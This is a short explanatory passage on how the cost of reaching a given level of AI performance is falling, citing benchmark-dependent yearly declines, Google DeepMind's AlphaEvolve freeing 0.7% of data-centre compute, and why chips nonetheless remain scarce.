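The result also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. Even the slower fall is far faster than the improvement in hardware.

Software can also get more work out of chips that are already running. Mint reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better way to spread work across Google's data centres, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing power.

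Chips remain scarce even though the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance is falling. Laboratories use much of what they save to train larger models and run more agents, and each new frontier model still takes more compute to train than the one before.
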